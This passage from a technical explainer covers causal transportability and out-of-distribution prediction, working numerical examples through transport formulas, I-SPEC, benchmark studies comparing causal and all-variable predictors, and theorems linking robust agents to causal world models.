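P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's records, so nobody has to run a trial in New York. Suppose a drug helps 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones. In Los Angeles, where 75% of patients are young, it helps 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 70% of them. In New York, where 25% are young, it helps 50%.

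Step 3 fails in the earlier example where Z is language skill instead of age. Suppose half the patients in each city are young, so the drug helps 60% in both. In Los Angeles, 90% of the young and 10% of the old pass a language test, and the drug helps 76% of those who pass and 44% of those who fail. New York uses a harder test, which half as many people in each age group pass. Reweighting the Los Angeles results by New York's pass rate of 25% gives 52% instead of the correct 60%. The language test is a collider between S and age, so the mix of ages among people with the same result can differ between the two cities.

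A different formula applies if Z lies between the treatment and recovery. Suppose Z is blood pressure, and the drug controls it in 90% of treated patients in Los Angeles but only 50% in New York. In both cities, 80% of treated patients with controlled blood pressure recover, compared with 40% of other treated patients. The recovery rate with the drug is then 76% in Los Angeles and 60% in New York. The 50% weights used for New York come from people there who already take the drug, so they are valid only if nothing unmeasured affects both who takes it and their blood pressure.

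For more complicated diagrams, Bareinboim and Pearl use the do-calculus, a set of rules for rewriting expressions that contain "do". An effect is transportable if the rules can turn it into an expression in which each term is missing S or "do". Terms without S can come from the trial, and terms without "do" can come from the new population's records. Their algorithm finds such an expression whenever one exists.

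### If the populations have different graphs

This theory assumes that every variable has the same direct causes in both populations, although the functions relating variables to their causes may differ in any way. Bareinboim and Pearl suggest in a footnote that researchers can relax this assumption by starting from the new population's graph and adding S arrows as before.

Relying on the new population's graph can go wrong when the old population has an arrow that the new one lacks. Suppose hospital A runs a trial of a heart drug that works less well in older patients, and doctors at hospital B have removed the effect of age on blood pressure. B's graph is age → heart disease ← blood pressure, with an S arrow into blood pressure. Blood pressure d-separates S from heart disease in this graph, so the drug's effect among patients with high blood pressure should be the same at both hospitals.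 But those patients are older than average at A and not at B, so the drug will work better for them at B.

Keeping the arrow age → blood pressure in the diagram prevents the error, because blood pressure is then a collider between S and age. *Transportability without Graphs* defines the diagram to include every arrow that exists in either population, so this arrow stays. Researchers could then transport the effect for each combination of age and blood pressure.

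### Transport with an uncertain graph

A learned graph often leaves some arrows undirected, and the choice between the formulas above can depend on those arrows. Subbaswamy and Saria (2020), in *I-SPEC*, propose a method that works with the whole equivalence class. It aims to predict a target variable in populations that have supplied no data:

1. Pool the datasets, add a label for the population, and run FCI with the rule that no variable causes the label.
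2. Use the graph to decide which mechanisms might change. Variables next to the label are the obvious candidates, but researchers can add or remove some.
3. Search for a way of predicting the target that doesn't depend on those mechanisms in any graph of the class, and keep the one that does best on held-out data.

The predictions may use interventional distributions, which can retain information that ordinary conditioning would lose. Suppose 20% of patients are ill, illness causes fever, and a treatment reduces fever. Fever occurs in 30% of treated ill patients, 90% of untreated ill patients and 10% of healthy patients. Doctors at hospital A treat 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy, so a treated patient with a fever has an 87% chance of being ill. At a hospital that treats everybody, the chance is 43%.

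If the treatment policy can change, no set of these variables gives a stable prediction by ordinary conditioning, and researchers would have to use the base rate of 20%. However, the probability of illness given fever and do(treatment) is 43% at both hospitals. This probability uses the base rate and the effect of treatment on fever, but it does not use the doctors' decision as evidence about the patient.

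Subbaswamy and Saria assume faithfulness and a single underlying graph for all populations, including those not yet seen. Their guarantee covers only changes in the mechanisms that researchers declare changeable. If hospitals A and B use the same imaging protocol and a third hospital uses a different one, researchers will find no evidence in the pooled data from A and B that they should declare the imaging mechanism changeable.

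*Transportability without Graphs* compares a trial in one population with ordinary records from another, without learning a graph. It looks for a set of covariates that meets two conditions: patients with the same covariates respond alike in both populations, and within those groups nothing else affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers. If both hold, the trial and the records should show the same recovery rates for each covariate group.

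The method tests this with a Bayesian comparison. It calculates how well the target population's records predict the trial's outcomes, compares that with how well a model that ignores the records predicts them, and gives each hypothesis a prior probability of 50%. If a suitable set exists, at least one lies within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting the outcome. The algorithm searches only there, adding or removing one variable at a time.

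This comparison can mislead when two errors cancel. Suppose the drug helps 80% of young patients in the Los Angeles trial and would help only 70% in New York, but New York doctors prescribe it mainly to healthier patients, so 80% of those who take it recover. The two datasets agree, so the method would accept the wrong figure of 80%. The paper must assume that such coincidences don't occur, much as PC assumes faithfulness.

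### Effects without an exact formula

Some effects have no transport formula, and some formulas need data that nobody has collected. In these cases, Felekis and colleagues calculate an interval for the effect. They learn a single map from the first population's causal model to the second's, changing only the mechanisms known to differ. If no map fits exactly, the best map's error determines how wide the interval must be.

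In the drug example, the transport formula can't give a single number if nobody has recorded ages in New York, but it can still give a useful interval. If between 25% and 50% of patients there are young, the drug must help between 50% and 60% of all patients there.

Felekis and colleagues also need a limit on how far the mechanisms can shift, and they assume that the populations share a graph and that researchers know which mechanisms shifted. On simulated data and a real ecological dataset, their intervals contained the true effect when the assumed limit was large enough to cover the actual shift. In practice, researchers would have to choose that limit without knowing how large the shift is.

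Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, extend the theory to data that don't consist of independent cases from a few fixed populations. In one of their examples, a factory wants to replace one step of a three-step process and predict how the whole process will then run, using a long record of the old process and separate test results for the new step. Their method describes where and when each mechanism stays the same and uses that to combine the mechanisms. It reproduces the standard transport results, but it starts from a known structure and doesn't address selection or missing ranges of values.

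### Predicting from causes or from effects

For a prediction without an intervention, a causal graph may not be needed. Suppose X → Y → W, and the task is to predict Y. Let

Y = X + noise

W = Y + noise

where X and the noise in Y have a variance of 1. In the data used for training, the noise in W has a variance of only 0.1, so W is almost a copy of Y. The table gives the average squared error when that variance changes and the fitted rules stay the same:

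| Variance of the noise in W | Predicting from X | Predicting from W | Predicting from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (training) | 1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.1 | 8.3 |

The rule based on X has the same error at every noise level, because the mechanism for Y does not change. The rule based on W gets worse as the noise increases, but it still predicts better than the rule based on X until the noise variance reaches about 1.1, eleven times its value in training. A predictor can therefore lose most of its accuracy and still be a better choice than a stable one.

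The ranking also depends on which mechanism changes. If the noise in W stays at 0.1 but the effect of X on Y doubles, the error from predicting Y with X rises from 1 to 2, while the error from predicting it with W stays at about 0.10. Predicting Y from its causes protects against changes in every mechanism except Y's own.

PC would return X – Y – W, without arrowheads, in all of these populations. To choose between the two rules, researchers would also need the edge directions and some idea of what is likely to change.

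### Sixteen prediction tasks

In 2024, Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested whether models that use only causes do better in new populations. They took 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several populations. For every task they sorted the variables into groups, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner:

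- Causal variables almost certainly affect the outcome, and the reverse is hard to argue.
- Arguably causal variables include the causal ones and those that plausibly affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them.
- Anti-causal variables are almost certainly effects of the outcome.

For diabetes, with populations defined by race, four of the 25 variables were causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Another 17 were arguably causal. Obesity was only arguably causal because diabetes treatment can cause weight gain, and high blood pressure was anti-causal. In two intensive-care tasks, only five of 7,491 variables counted as causal.

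Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model, from tree ensembles to neural networks, on each group of variables. They tuned each kind 50 times, chose the best by its accuracy in the training populations, and tested it on a new population. In all 16 tasks, the models with every variable were more accurate than those with only causal variables in both the training and new populations, and their accuracy fell no more between the two. Adding anti-causal variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in new populations.

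Learning the structure from data didn't help either. The PC algorithm and invariant causal prediction failed to run or selected variables that did no better than the arguably causal group. Eight tasks had enough training populations to use methods designed to find invariant relationships, and on those tasks the methods did about as well as ordinary models trained on causal variables.

The toy example suggests how this could happen even if the theory is correct. Effects of the outcome often carry a lot of information about it, and these populations may differ too little to cancel that advantage. Causal predictors are guaranteed the lowest possible worst-case error if the other variables can change by any amount, but they may be far from the best choice for a particular new hospital.

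The guarantee also requires data on all the direct causes of the outcome. Suppose Y = X + H + noise, and nobody records H. If the average of H is 2 units higher in a new population, the squared error of a rule based on X rises by 4, even though the effect of X on Y hasn't changed. Four variables can't include every cause of diabetes, so the guarantee didn't apply to the causal models in the study. Nastl and Hardt accept the theory but doubt that data of this kind meet its assumptions, and they argue that supporters of causal methods should find real datasets where those methods predict better.

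*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) re-examines three of the tasks where causal variables did worst. Many of the variables labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, had relationships to the outcome that changed a great deal between populations. Many of the non-causal variables had relationships to it that barely changed, so it is no surprise that they helped.

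Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured causes interfered, and they fault the study for not checking stability before choosing variables. Their conclusion is a fair explanation of the results. But if researchers counted a variable as causal only when its relationship to the outcome was stable, causal variables would give stable predictions by definition. That criterion would also offer little help with a hospital that hasn't supplied data yet.

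They also simulated an outcome that was the sum of a causal variable's effect, the contribution of several "non-causal" variables, and noise. The model with all variables did better when the contribution of the non-causal variables kept its sign in the new population, and the causal model did better when the sign reversed. However, the simulation computes the outcome from the non-causal variables, so by the usual definition they are causes too. It shows that a relationship that reverses is dangerous to rely on, regardless of the direction of causation.

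### What a few cases from the new population add

Researchers often have a few labelled cases from the new population, which they can use to choose between a causal predictor and one that uses every variable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines how many cases they need to make this choice.

Their main example is a simplified model of skin cancer, Y, with two causes and two symptoms:

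Y = X₁ + X₂ + noise

X₃ = Y + noise

X₄ = Y + noise

All the noise terms have a variance of 1, as do X₁ and X₂. In the new population, the averages of X₁ and X₂ rise by t, and so does the part of X₃ that doesn't come from Y. The mechanism for X₄ stays the same. For rules fitted in the old population, the errors in the new one are:

| Variables used | Error | Error at t = 1 | Error at t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
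| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom, X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The rule with all four variables is best for shifts up to about 1.2, and it beats the rule with only the causes for shifts up to about 2.4. Someone who knows the graph and that X₄ is the only stable symptom can predict better than with the causes alone. Without hidden common causes, the largest safe set contains every variable except the effects of Y whose mechanisms may change and anything downstream of those effects.

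The number of new cases needed to choose between two rules is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. For the last two rows of the example, Δ is 0.06 at t = 1 and 0.83 at t = 3, so the larger shift requires about a fifteenth as many cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can do fundamentally better. With too few cases, any procedure will sometimes have an excess error of at least Δ/8. Choosing the worse rule matters less when Δ is small, because the two rules then have similar errors.

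The procedure splits the new cases in half and uses one half to discard every candidate rule that predicts much worse than a model trained only on the new population. This guards against the old data making predictions worse. The procedure then averages the remaining rules, discards those far from the average, and repeats until nothing changes. The guarantees cover linear models with bounded variables and require plenty of data from the old population.

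Knowing more of the graph helps because it leaves fewer candidate sets of variables. Suppose researchers have two old populations that differ only in X₁. Every set that includes X₁ then passes a test of invariance, and X₁ is the only variable these sets share. Invariant causal prediction would therefore use X₁ alone, and its error in the new population would be 2 + t². Kostin and colleagues keep all eight sets as candidates and use new cases to choose among them. In 3,000 simulated runs, four new cases were too few to tell the sets apart at medium shifts, and eight new cases gave much lower errors.

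Even knowing the whole graph may not shorten the list. If Y causes every other variable and all their mechanisms may change, then for each subset of those variables, the rule using exactly that subset is best in some possible new population. With ten of them, there are 1,024 candidates.

They also tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a lamp, polarizers and sensors whose causal structure is known from physics. The old data came from three settings of the device, with 10,000 measurements each, and the new data came from an intervention that caused a strong shift. The rule trained on all the old data had the highest error, followed by anchor regression and then invariant causal prediction. Anchor regression is designed to withstand only limited shifts. The new procedure had low error with only a few new measurements.

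A second test used the activity of ten genes in human cells, where unmeasured genes influence many of the measured ones. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of variables, so the researchers used all 512 possible sets as candidates. The test involved no causal knowledge, so any success would support the way the procedure combines rules, not the value of a graph. The researchers also chose the new population with the largest shift, while Nastl and Hardt took the differences between populations as they occurred in the original data. The two studies are compatible if large shifts are uncommon in data like Nastl and Hardt's.

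### What adapting to every shift requires

A rule based on W is good enough if the noise in W never changes much. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that if a decision-maker does well under every shift in a large family, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence the outcome it cares about.

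For example, suppose an agent must decide whether to treat a patient without knowing whether the patient is ill. Treatment gains one unit if the patient is ill and loses one if not, so the agent should treat when the probability of illness exceeds one half. Smoking raises that probability from 20% to 40%, and an observer wants to discover this from the agent's decisions alone.

The observer describes a population in which everybody is made to smoke and a random share q of people is made ill. The probability of illness is then q + (1 − q) · 0.4, so the best decision changes to treatment when q passes 1/6. If nobody smokes, it changes when q passes 3/8. The observer can use these two thresholds to calculate the 40% risk of illness for smokers and the 20% risk for nonsmokers. If illness caused smoking instead, making people smoke wouldn't affect their illness, and the two thresholds would be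 the same. The observer can therefore infer the direction of the arrow from the agent's decisions, but couldn't infer it from the joint distribution of smoking and illness.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Every variable has finitely many values, and the list of variables includes all common causes.
- The agent's decision affects the outcome directly, not by changing other variables that matter for the outcome.
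- The best decision depends on the distribution, which requires at least one relevant variable that the agent doesn't observe.
- The agent makes the best decision under every random mixture of local interventions, which change a variable without reference to any other, for instance by fixing its value.

The result holds for almost all models, in the same sense that faithfulness does. One exception is when a variable affects only the spread of another and the agent cares only about the average, because then no intervention on the first variable would change the best decision.

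Richens and Everitt also prove an approximate version for agents that make mistakes. If the agent's expected gain is always within δ of the best possible, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. In the example, an agent with δ = 0.1 might change its decision anywhere between a 45% and a 55% probability of illness. The observer's estimates would lie between 33% and 45% for smokers and between 11% and 27% for non-smokers, so the effect of smoking would still be visible. With δ = 0.2, the estimates would lie between 25% and 50% for smokers and between 0% and 33% for non-smokers. These ranges overlap, so the observer could miss the arrow. As δ grows, the observer will generally miss the weakest arrows first.

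They also prove the converse. An agent with an approximately correct causal model can make close to the best decisions under any of these shifts, and its losses grow in proportion to the model's errors. Learning to adapt to these shifts is therefore equivalent to learning the causal model.

Some kinds of adaptation are impossible with data from one population alone. Suppose a learner has data on features and labels from a single hospital and must predict well at hospitals where either may have shifted in any way. It would have to know whether the features cause the labels or the labels cause the features, which the joint distribution of the two doesn't determine without further assumptions. Unlabelled data from the new hospitals could help, because a shift in the labels changes the distribution of the features only if the labels are the cause.

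The word "learned" in the theorem fits best when the agent receives only a description of the shift, such as a doctor who hears that every patient on a new ward has had a certain treatment. If the agent can retrain on data from each new population, it may get the causal information from those data and need not have it beforehand. The theorem also doesn't cover selection, which isn't naturally an intervention on the variables. And it has limited implications for an agent that faces only a few mild shifts, as is probably the case in most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks. Richens and Everitt expect such an agent's decisions to reveal a less complete causal model.

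Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which an agent's actions can affect the outcome through other variables. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a similar result for a single fixed environment. An agent that can reach a sufficiently rich set of multi-step goals there must have learned an approximate model of how its actions change the environment.

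All three results treat the agent as a function that receives an explicit description of its task or population. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* removes that input, so the agent has to infer its situation from experience, and any model of the world must be in its memory. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) also leaves the planner uncertain about its situation, but gives it a causal model from the start. Possible shifts are represented as interventions on that model, and the planner tracks the probability of each shift while it acts.
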